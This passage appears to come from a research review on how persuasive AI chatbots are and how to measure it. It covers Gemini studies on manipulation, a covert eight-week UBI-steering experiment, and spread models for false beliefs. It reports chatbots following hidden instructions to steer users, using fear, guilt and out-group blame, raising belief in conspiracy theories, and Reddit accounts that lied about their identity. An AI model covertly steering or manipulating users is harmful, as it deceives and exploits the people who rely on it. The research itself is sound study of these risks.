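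Wu and colleagues tested this on 304 Americans, who judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. They answered on a slider that could not rest on 50, so everyone had to take a side. Very confident responses shifted people's conviction more but were less likely to make them switch sides. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misunderstood which side it was on. The researchers knew this only because they had asked, and without that question they might have mistaken the confusion for a backlash.

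Counting switches can miss large changes in belief. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 is counted, but someone who moves from 5 to 45 is not, because they haven't crossed the midpoint. Some people also cross the midpoint by chance, so a count of switches needs a control group as much as an average does.

Hackenburg and colleagues report both the average shift and the share of opponents who changed sides, and the two figures give rather different impressions. On average, the AI moved people 5 to 8 points further than the human persuaders did in the first experiment. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

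### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

One of the main outcomes Akbulut and colleagues measured was whether participants switched sides. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal of national interest, such as replacing India's farm subsidies. In finance they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health they chose between two supplements, of which one worked better and the other had fewer drawbacks. Chance put about a third of participants in each of three groups:

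- The control group read information cards that favoured one option.
- Another group talked to the model for at least five exchanges. It had a covert goal of promoting one option, and instructions not to invent facts or deceive.
- The last group talked to the model when it had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

People who initially opposed the promoted option counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already in favour counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80.

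Participants could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also commit money. In the policy studies, they could give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake a smaller bonus on their chosen investments, and in health, they could swap some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

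| Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
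| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues express these results as odds ratios, which can make the effect sound larger than percentages do. In finance, the odds of changing sides were 3.44 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards. Odds are the number of people who changed sides divided by the number who did not, so rates of 65% and 35% give an odds ratio of more than three, even though the first rate is less than twice the second.

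The model had its strongest effect on beliefs about investments, and it also persuaded more people in the investment studies to risk their bonus. In the policy studies, it raised the share of participants who signed a petition from 34% to about 40%, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. It had no detectable effect on actions in the health studies.

The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers had presented them as reviews by other users. In health, 58% of people strengthened their view after reading the cards, compared with only 17% in finance. Because the AI's effect was measured against that of the cards, the results don't show that people are safer from manipulation about health.

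#### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model check every reply from the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, blaming an out-group, and casting doubt on other sources of information. It found such tactics in 30.3% of replies with explicit instructions and 8.8% of replies without them.

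The extra manipulation made little difference in the policy studies, but explicit instructions led more people to strengthen their view in finance and more to change sides in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies, so the finance and health results are evidence about the effect of the instructions, not of the tactics.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. But the tactics were not randomly assigned to conversations, so the model might have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone, which would produce the same pattern.

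The frequencies are also less precise than they appear. The second model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. A stricter or looser definition of an appeal to fear could change both frequencies considerably.

#### Process harm, outcome harm and the limits of ethics

Process harm is the wrong of bypassing someone's reasoning, and a developer can estimate it before release by reading the model's replies. Outcome harm occurs when the new belief or action is against the person's own interests. The results give no evidence that process harm reliably predicts outcome harm, so developers still have reason to test manipulation on people.

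The study measures only part of outcome harm. It shows that people changed their minds, but moving money into a riskier fund or choosing the gentler of two supplements is not necessarily against anyone's interests. Akbulut and colleagues could not measure much more than this, because no ethics board would let them trick people into losing their savings or taking something dangerous. They invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and kept the sums small. At the end, participants watched a video about the deception and had to complete a quiz on it.

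Experiments like these, which use mild harms as stand-ins for serious ones, could overestimate or underestimate an AI's influence. People may risk a dollar on a chatbot's advice but think much harder before risking their pension. But someone who is ill or in debt may be easier to exploit than a participant with nothing at stake. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", and an ethical experiment cannot produce direct evidence of such harm.

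What people say and what they do can also vary separately across populations. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing than others to commit their names or money, yet they strengthened their views less often. These results combine the AI groups with the control group, so they describe differences between populations, not the effect of the model. Still, they are a reason not to use a belief score from one country to predict behaviour in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed detectably from those in the UK or the US.

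### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers can gauge how strong AI persuasion is by comparing it with the best that people can do. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three dealt with ten British policy issues. To give the human side a fair chance, the researchers recruited the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and canvassers from a fundraising company. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, and the top prize was £1,000.

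| Persuader | Average shift compared with a placebo conversation |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI models seem to have won largely by writing more. They averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then limited some of the AI models to human length and speed. Their estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Because people were randomly assigned to the slower AI, this is good evidence that the volume and speed of writing matter. It also means that the 13 points depend on readers who tolerate long messages.

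The last experiment tested whether AI could change what people do with real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser, or to an AI about something non-political, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

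Giving away money is better evidence than a rating because it costs the participant something, but someone who wants to please the researchers could easily give up a pound. Effects on attitudes also don't reliably carry over to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found no correlation between the two, and found that conversations full of information, the kind that changed opinions most, were less effective at getting people to act.

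### Asking again after months

Much of a shift in belief can disappear before anyone has an occasion to act on it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the policy issues again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about a £1 bonus.

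These figures do not form a single curve of forgetting, because the studies used different models and issues. They do help address the concern that participants only wanted to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effects of politeness or inattention would be unlikely to last for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't explain the other 11. People may have changed their minds and then returned to their old views as they forgot the arguments or heard better ones, or some may never have believed what they told the researchers on the day.

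### When a changed belief is a harm

The same design can detect improvements in people's beliefs. The AI Trials Observatory (Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, November 2026) is a continually updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of beliefs. Velez and colleagues report its finding that, across nine trials, conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is a large effect for persuasion research, and presumably a good one. Costello and colleagues showed that a chatbot can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, so we can't tell from a model's persuasive power alone whether it will do harm.

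A changed belief is harmful only if it is false or leads to some loss. Most of the opinions in these experiments are about what a government should do, and supporting a policy more is not a harm. A gift to Save the Children benefits somebody, and it harms the donor only if they were misled or could not afford it. To find evidence of harm, researchers have to examine what the AI told people and what those people did as a result.

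Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to fact-check the conversations in their study. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. A model that argues with false claims could therefore misinform people without their realising it and still score just as high on persuasion.

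All these measurements concern people who were already in the conversation. In the experiments on policy issues, the researchers paid participants to talk to a stranger about a subject the participants had not brought up, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. This design is good at establishing how such a conversation affects the person who has it. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people would have one without being paid, and Velez and colleagues' eight-week field experiment suggests that the number may be small.

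## How much of the effect remains in ordinary use?

A persuasive message changes people's minds only if it reaches them and they accept it. The political scientist John Zaller set out these two steps, receiving and accepting, in 1992. An experiment that pays people to talk to a persuasive chatbot guarantees the first step and measures the second, so it can easily overstate how much the same chatbot would persuade people in ordinary use. It could also understate the effect, because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, while an ordinary user may have talked to the same one every day for months.

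The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence on how these two errors balance out, because it measured both kinds of persuasion in one sample. They wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to steer users. Something like this had happened in May 2025, when Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were too blatant to miss, but users might not notice the effect of a subtler instruction.

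### The chatbot and the three groups

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, to stand in for the commercial products people already used. Participants could import their preferences from another chatbot and choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 (the default) and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, they earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the platform rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

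The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- 1,422 people spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI).
- 1,106 people, the control group, used the chatbot without that instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

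Universal basic income (UBI) means regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers chose it because they thought people's views on it would be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It is also relevant to jobs, money and automation, which people discuss with chatbots far more often than abortion or immigration. The hidden instruction told the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally.

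The chatbot had few openings to raise UBI, and after five weeks the topic had come up in conversations with only a third of the people in the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggestions for conversations about money and the economy on the home page. All three groups got these features, so the comparison between them remained fair. By the end, that share had risen to 60%, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

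### Eight weeks compared with one conversation

The researchers combined participants' answers to three questions about UBI into an index. They also treated one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical yes-or-no vote. The table shows how far participants moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
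|---|---|---|
| Three-question index | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

One conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of hints. The effect of the covert hints on the index is barely statistically significant, and only with the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance. The effect on the yes-or-no question could easily be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. Dropout is unlikely to explain these results, since 81% of each group answered the final survey.

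The models were persuasive in a separate test with 1,000 paid participants, where a single conversation about UBI shifted opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

### How much of the gap is due to exposure

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who never heard its argument. It estimates what a company would achieve by adding such an instruction, but it doesn't show how persuasive the argument was to the people who heard it.

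To estimate that, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the share of people the instruction reached. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% because it leaves out conversations in which the chatbot mentioned UBI without clearly taking its side.) If the other 49% were unaffected, then

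*0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached + 0.49 × 0*

and the effect on those reached is 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. Velez and colleagues report 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. This is the complier effect, meaning the effect on people who heard the argument because of the group they were in.

The calculation assumes that the assignment did not cause anyone to hear fewer arguments, which is safe here because fewer than 1% of people in the other groups heard any. It also assumes that the instruction affected people only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If the vaguer mentions also changed some minds, 0.068 is a little too high.

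Exposure therefore explains only part of the tenfold gap. If a covert mention had been as persuasive as the overt conversation, reaching 51% of people would have produced an average effect of 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Many people never heard the argument, which accounts for a factor of about two, and those who did were persuaded much less, which accounts for a factor of about five.

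### Why a mention does less than a conversation

The most obvious reason is that a mention is short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an overt one. The covert sentences also appeared while the person was trying to do something else.

A pilot study on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main reason the UBI hints had so little effect. During the four weeks of familiarisation, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a hidden instruction about social media and mental health. It told the chatbot to argue to half of the users that social media is beneficial and to give the other half a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the UBI hints, although its purpose was just as hidden. The two results are not strictly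 comparable, because the topics differ and the pilot's instruction allowed a full argument instead of a sentence or two. But they fit the idea that the effect depends on whether the conversation is about the topic.

Timing also makes the covert effect look smaller. People in the overt group answered the questions right after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. In the pilot, the effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine. In the UBI experiment, 24% of final-survey respondents had had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, and the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people's own behaviour during the experiment determined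 whether they were in this group.

A fairer comparison would have measured the overt effect after a delay too. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD overt effect lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would have shrunk to about 0.14 SD, roughly four times the covert effect rather than ten times.

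Hearing the argument more often did not appear to make it more persuasive. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many chances each person would give the chatbot to make its argument. The third of people with the most predicted chances later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views changed no more than those of the bottom third.

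This is weaker evidence against a cumulative effect than it seems. If the effect had been proportional to the number of conversations, it would have been around 0.05 SD in the top third and 0.02 SD in the bottom third. A difference that small is well within the experiment's margin of error. The result rules out a steep increase with exposure, but not a proportional one. It is also little evidence of what would happen to someone who heard the argument 50 times.

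### What the users noticed

People partly noticed the covert persuasion, even at one or two sentences at a time. Compared with the control group, people with the covert chatbot were more likely to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The openly persuasive chatbot was much easier to spot, and people rated it 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn.

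Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, because users who sense it may leave, but their evidence is suggestive at best. People in the covert group said they were less keen to continue, yet they sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the platform just as much. But the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week, so their behaviour is a poor guide to whether they would have left a commercial product.

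The researchers replayed the opening messages of 437 covert conversations with the overt instruction and had an automated scoring model predict which reply people would prefer. It picked the covert reply in 67% of pairs. If people do like the overt replies less, arguing harder would probably widen the gap.

Outsiders could also look for covert persuasion in a chatbot's replies, since it has to appear there. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watch for a political shift in its answers. The auditors would need to ask about the right subjects, because even a chatbot with standing instructions to promote or attack universal basic income left it out of more than 96% of its conversations.

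### Reasons to expect more or less in practice

The experiment's design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked a topic on which people's opinions are weakly held, paid people to use the chatbot, and added features to steer conversations towards the economy. On a subject like abortion, which made up 0.04% of conversations on the platform, a chatbot would have far fewer chances to persuade people, and their opinions would be firmer.

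Other features of the study limited how persuasive the chatbot was. Its instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models to be persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute expects such training to increase persuasiveness more than building larger models would, and found that techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. A company could also influence which sources its chatbot draws on, or slant its answers on many topics at once. The participants had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary.

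The experiment's participants were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

A small effect per person could still matter if it reached enough people. If a company with 50 million users gave its chatbot such an instruction, a shift of one percentage point would be 500,000 people, and the top of the confidence interval, 3.7 points, would be 1.85 million. The interval also includes no effect at all, so these figures are more a reason to run larger experiments than an estimate of harm. Velez and colleagues say that effects of this size could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots in more parts of their lives.

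### What it costs to get people to listen

A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience, but everyone else, including political campaigns and foreign governments, has to find one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much that costs.

Researchers first ran two survey experiments, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a video immediately raised support for a policy on college fees by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained a month later. The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot and calculated what each would cost per persuaded voter, assuming that every conversation had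 this 5-point lasting effect.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited with adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, adverts on Meta's platforms that offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

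On these figures, chatbots are cheaper than ordinary campaigning, but the comparison depends almost entirely on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a YouTube advert's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for adverts and assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. They chose these assumptions to avoid overestimating how well existing methods work, and they acknowledge that this may favour chatbots.

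Using the experts' median instead reverses the ranking. Adverts would then have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any chatbot method. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The widely quoted $48 to $74 is therefore better understood as a favourable case for chatbots than as a forecast.

Scale is a more serious obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The survey panel has only about 110,000 active American users, and chatbot conversations with all of them would produce about 5,500 votes.

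Newer models are better at persuading people once a conversation has started. A follow-up study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found that seven more recent models together outperformed campaign advertisements. A more persuasive model lowers the cost per persuaded voter proportionally, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to click on an advert and start talking about politics.

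*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the same point more generally. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easy, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an existing view is harder still. Velez and colleagues released their results almost three months later. The results support him on attention, since four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic despite considerable effort by the researchers. They give less support to his claim about changing views. A single overt conversation moved the hypothetical vote by 21 points in the same population, so people's views were not especially hard to change once they were engaged, at least on a topic they had not thought about much.

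Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that participants in experiments have volunteered their attention and tend to treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source, while a canvasser at the door has to get people to listen. He cites one campaign in the 2026 midterms that reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters its chatbot texted. He concludes that persuasion in experiments does not translate into persuasion in the real world. That conclusion is too strong if the main problem is reach, because a chatbot that few people answer may still be very persuasive to those who do.

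The same objection applies to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch estimates that AI's persuasive ability lies between that of an average person and an average professional, and gives more weight to its apparently small impact in the world than to the experiments. But a small impact is poor evidence of low ability if few people pay attention to AI's attempts at persuasion.

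Linch also describes a case in which AI did better outside the laboratory. OpenAI had people rate arguments written by GPT-4o in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions for others to argue against. The model's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. The two figures measure different things, and the accounts lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. Still, the forum's users had come looking for counterarguments, so the chatbot did not have to win their attention or hide that it was arguing. Results from paid experiments may carry over much better to forums like this than to ordinary conversations with an assistant.

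### Longer acquaintance with a chatbot

Four weeks is a short time for people who use a chatbot every day, and a chatbot that remembers its users might gain more influence over them with time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of the user's earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and in a third, it received no information about the user.

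Personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD, though the gap narrowed later. The researchers suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for the chatbot to know things about them so soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember. It did already have instructions on how to personalise its replies, which the researchers acknowledge may account for the difference.

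Some results hinted at greater influence. The rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster when their chatbot had a memory. At the end, these people also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a puzzle about unusual uses for household objects, but they were no more likely to accept impossible ones. The results on disclosure and plausible suggestions came from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for the number of tests, so either could be a fluke.

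Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure, but every group talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear how the answers would have changed over five days of surveys without one. In the UBI experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

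Longer studies have measured attachment and well-being rather than changes in belief. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longitudinal studies at the UK AI Security Institute in which people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. If that pattern is common, some users will spend a lot of time with chatbots, and a chatbot that promotes something would have many more chances to do so than the one in the UBI experiment had.

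Long-term use is also difficult to study, because people drop out of studies or stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether.

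## How can the spread of a false belief be measured?

A false belief that starts in a conversation with a chatbot can reach people who have never used the chatbot, when the user repeats it to a friend or posts it online. Experiments that follow only the user miss these people. Researchers who want to include them mostly study social media, where they can at least see what people post. But the number of posts, the number of views and the number of people who believe the claim are different, and people often quote one as if it were another.

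### From items produced to people convinced

Five quantities describe how far a falsehood has travelled, and each requires different data.

| Quantity | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Items produced | Records of what an AI system or a set of accounts put out, and a way to recognise the false items |
| Views | The platform's own logs |
| Distinct people reached | Logs that show which views came from the same person, preferably across platforms, without fake accounts |
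| People who believe it because they saw it | Surveys of people who saw the item and of similar people who didn't, preferably with chance deciding who saw it |
| People who pass it on | Records of shares, plus private messages and conversations, which researchers can hardly ever observe |

A campaign can produce a lot of content and reach almost nobody. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes a pro-Chinese spam network that ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. All the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts.

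View counts can mislead too. Press reports said that posts by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that ran covert political campaigns online, may have reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook. Nimmo objects that this figure left out the IRA's posts on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and did not show how often each person saw its material. It also counted everyone who could have seen a post, whether or not they noticed it.

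Researchers without access to a platform's logs have to use a cruder measure of exposure. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) takes the number of followers of the account that posted each tweet and adds these numbers up over all the tweets. The paper calls this an indirect indicator, which is fair, because someone who follows one account that tweets 50 times is counted 50 times, even if they didn't see most of the tweets.

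Even an exact count of the people a claim reached would be a poor measure of how many came to believe it. Some of them believed it already, some scrolled past it, and some saw it only because a friend was making fun of it. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) cites an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, which found that reshared posts increased the reach of political news on social media but had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions.

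Some researchers compare places instead of people. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes one such study from early 2021. The amount of vaccine misinformation shared by Twitter users in an American county predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. But a local news story could have caused both the sharing and the change in hesitancy. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) adds that it is hard in such studies to establish who in an area was exposed to the misinformation.

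### The multiplier

Passing a belief on can add a little to a chatbot's direct effect or multiply it many times over. Suppose a chatbot convinces 1,000 people, and each person convinced goes on to convince *r* others on average. If *r* is 0.2, the first 1,000 people convince 200, who convince 40, who convince 8, and so on. As long as *r* is below 1 and stays the same in every round,

*total = direct effect × (1 + r + r² + r³ + ...) = direct effect × 1/(1 − r)*

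The total is 1,250 when *r* = 0.2, a quarter more than the direct effect, and 10,000 when *r* = 0.9, ten times the direct effect. The later rounds are easy to forget. If every two believers convince one more person, the multiplier is 1.5 after one round, but it reaches 2 if each new group of believers goes on to convince others at the same rate.

When *r* reaches 1, the formula involves dividing by zero. Each round then adds another 1,000 believers, so the total depends only on how many rounds there are. If *r* is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Growth eventually stops because believers run out of people to convince and *r* falls. The final number then depends mostly on the size of the population and hardly at all on how many people the chatbot convinced directly, so a laboratory estimate of the chatbot's persuasiveness would be of little use for predicting the total.

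When *r* is close to 1, small errors in estimating it change the multiplier a lot. If the estimate is 0.9 but could be off by 0.05 either way, the multiplier could be between about 7 and 20. With *r* = 0.9, it also takes 22 rounds, counting the chatbot's own, for the belief to reach 90% of its total spread, so a study that ends after a few rounds would measure only a small part of it.

Treating *r* as constant is a simplification. Someone who talked to a chatbot for ten minutes has arguments to repeat, but a friend who heard a shortened version may have fewer, and *r* would then fall from one round to the next. A convert counts towards the harm only if they would not have picked up the rumour elsewhere.

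Epidemic models sort people into groups, such as those who have not heard a rumour and those who are spreading it, and estimate how quickly people move between them, a rate that can vary. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) makes the rate depend on cues in users' behaviour, such as the sentiment they express. This improved the model's fit only where the cues varied a lot. One of its simulations implies that intervening within two days of a surge in sentiment could reduce total exposure by a third. Belief would fall by the same proportion only if the people spared exposure were as easy to convince as the rest.

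Another model, from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), treats seeing a post and reacting to it as separate stages. It simulates *prebunking*, or warning people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them. The effect size comes from earlier research on YouTube, where the most successful warning made a difference equivalent to at most about 6.5 percentage points. The simulation assumes that this effect transfers from YouTube to Twitter, that it lasts a full month, and that people who become less susceptible to misinformation share proportionally less of it.

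### Believing and posting

Research by Costello and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that last assumption, because belief and willingness to post did not change together. Their four experiments had 3,996 participants in total, but only the last experiment measured posting. In it, people wrote imaginary social media posts before and after talking to a chatbot. Five language models rated how far each post supported or opposed the conspiracy theory, and the researchers took the median rating. They counted someone as willing to post in favour of the theory if the post supported it and the person put the likelihood of sharing it above 50 out of 100.

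Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief in the theories without a statistically significant increase in people's readiness to post supporting them. Arguing against a theory affected posting much more. Across all four models, it lowered the share of people ready to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share ready to post against it by 22.2 points.

Costello and colleagues report that arguments against the theories changed posting 28 times as much as arguments for them. Most of that ratio is due to GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and so reduced readiness to post in favour of it by 20.8 points. In conversations where the models did as instructed, the ratio was about three. That lower ratio is the better guide to people's own reluctance to spread a conspiracy theory, while the ratio of 28 reflects what these four models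 would do in a misleading campaign.

Changes in belief explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in how much people's posting changed. The correlation between the two was 0.41 among people who heard the case for a theory and 0.34 among those who heard the case against it. Even among people whose belief did not move towards the chatbot's position, arguments against the theory had a larger effect on posting than arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing what might be false because doing so can damage their reputation.

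If the same holds outside the experiment, *r* is lower for false beliefs than for corrections, and a chatbot that misleads people would do most of its damage to the people it talks to. That is encouraging, but the posts were hypothetical. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that stated intentions to share are a reasonable proxy for real sharing. Still, people risk their reputations most when they post publicly, and they may be less careful in a message to a relative. The participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, and committed believers might post more freely. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone would have believed the posts, so it helps estimate how many people try to pass a belief on, but not how many succeed.

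Measuring one belief at a time can also miss some of the effect, because the number of false beliefs can grow without anyone passing them on. In exploratory analyses, people whom the chatbot persuaded of one conspiracy theory became more inclined to believe others that the conversation had not covered.

### When the control group hears the message too

An ordinary randomised experiment is badly suited to measuring spread because it assumes that treating one person has no effect on anyone else. If participants talk to each other, some of the control group will hear the message second-hand.

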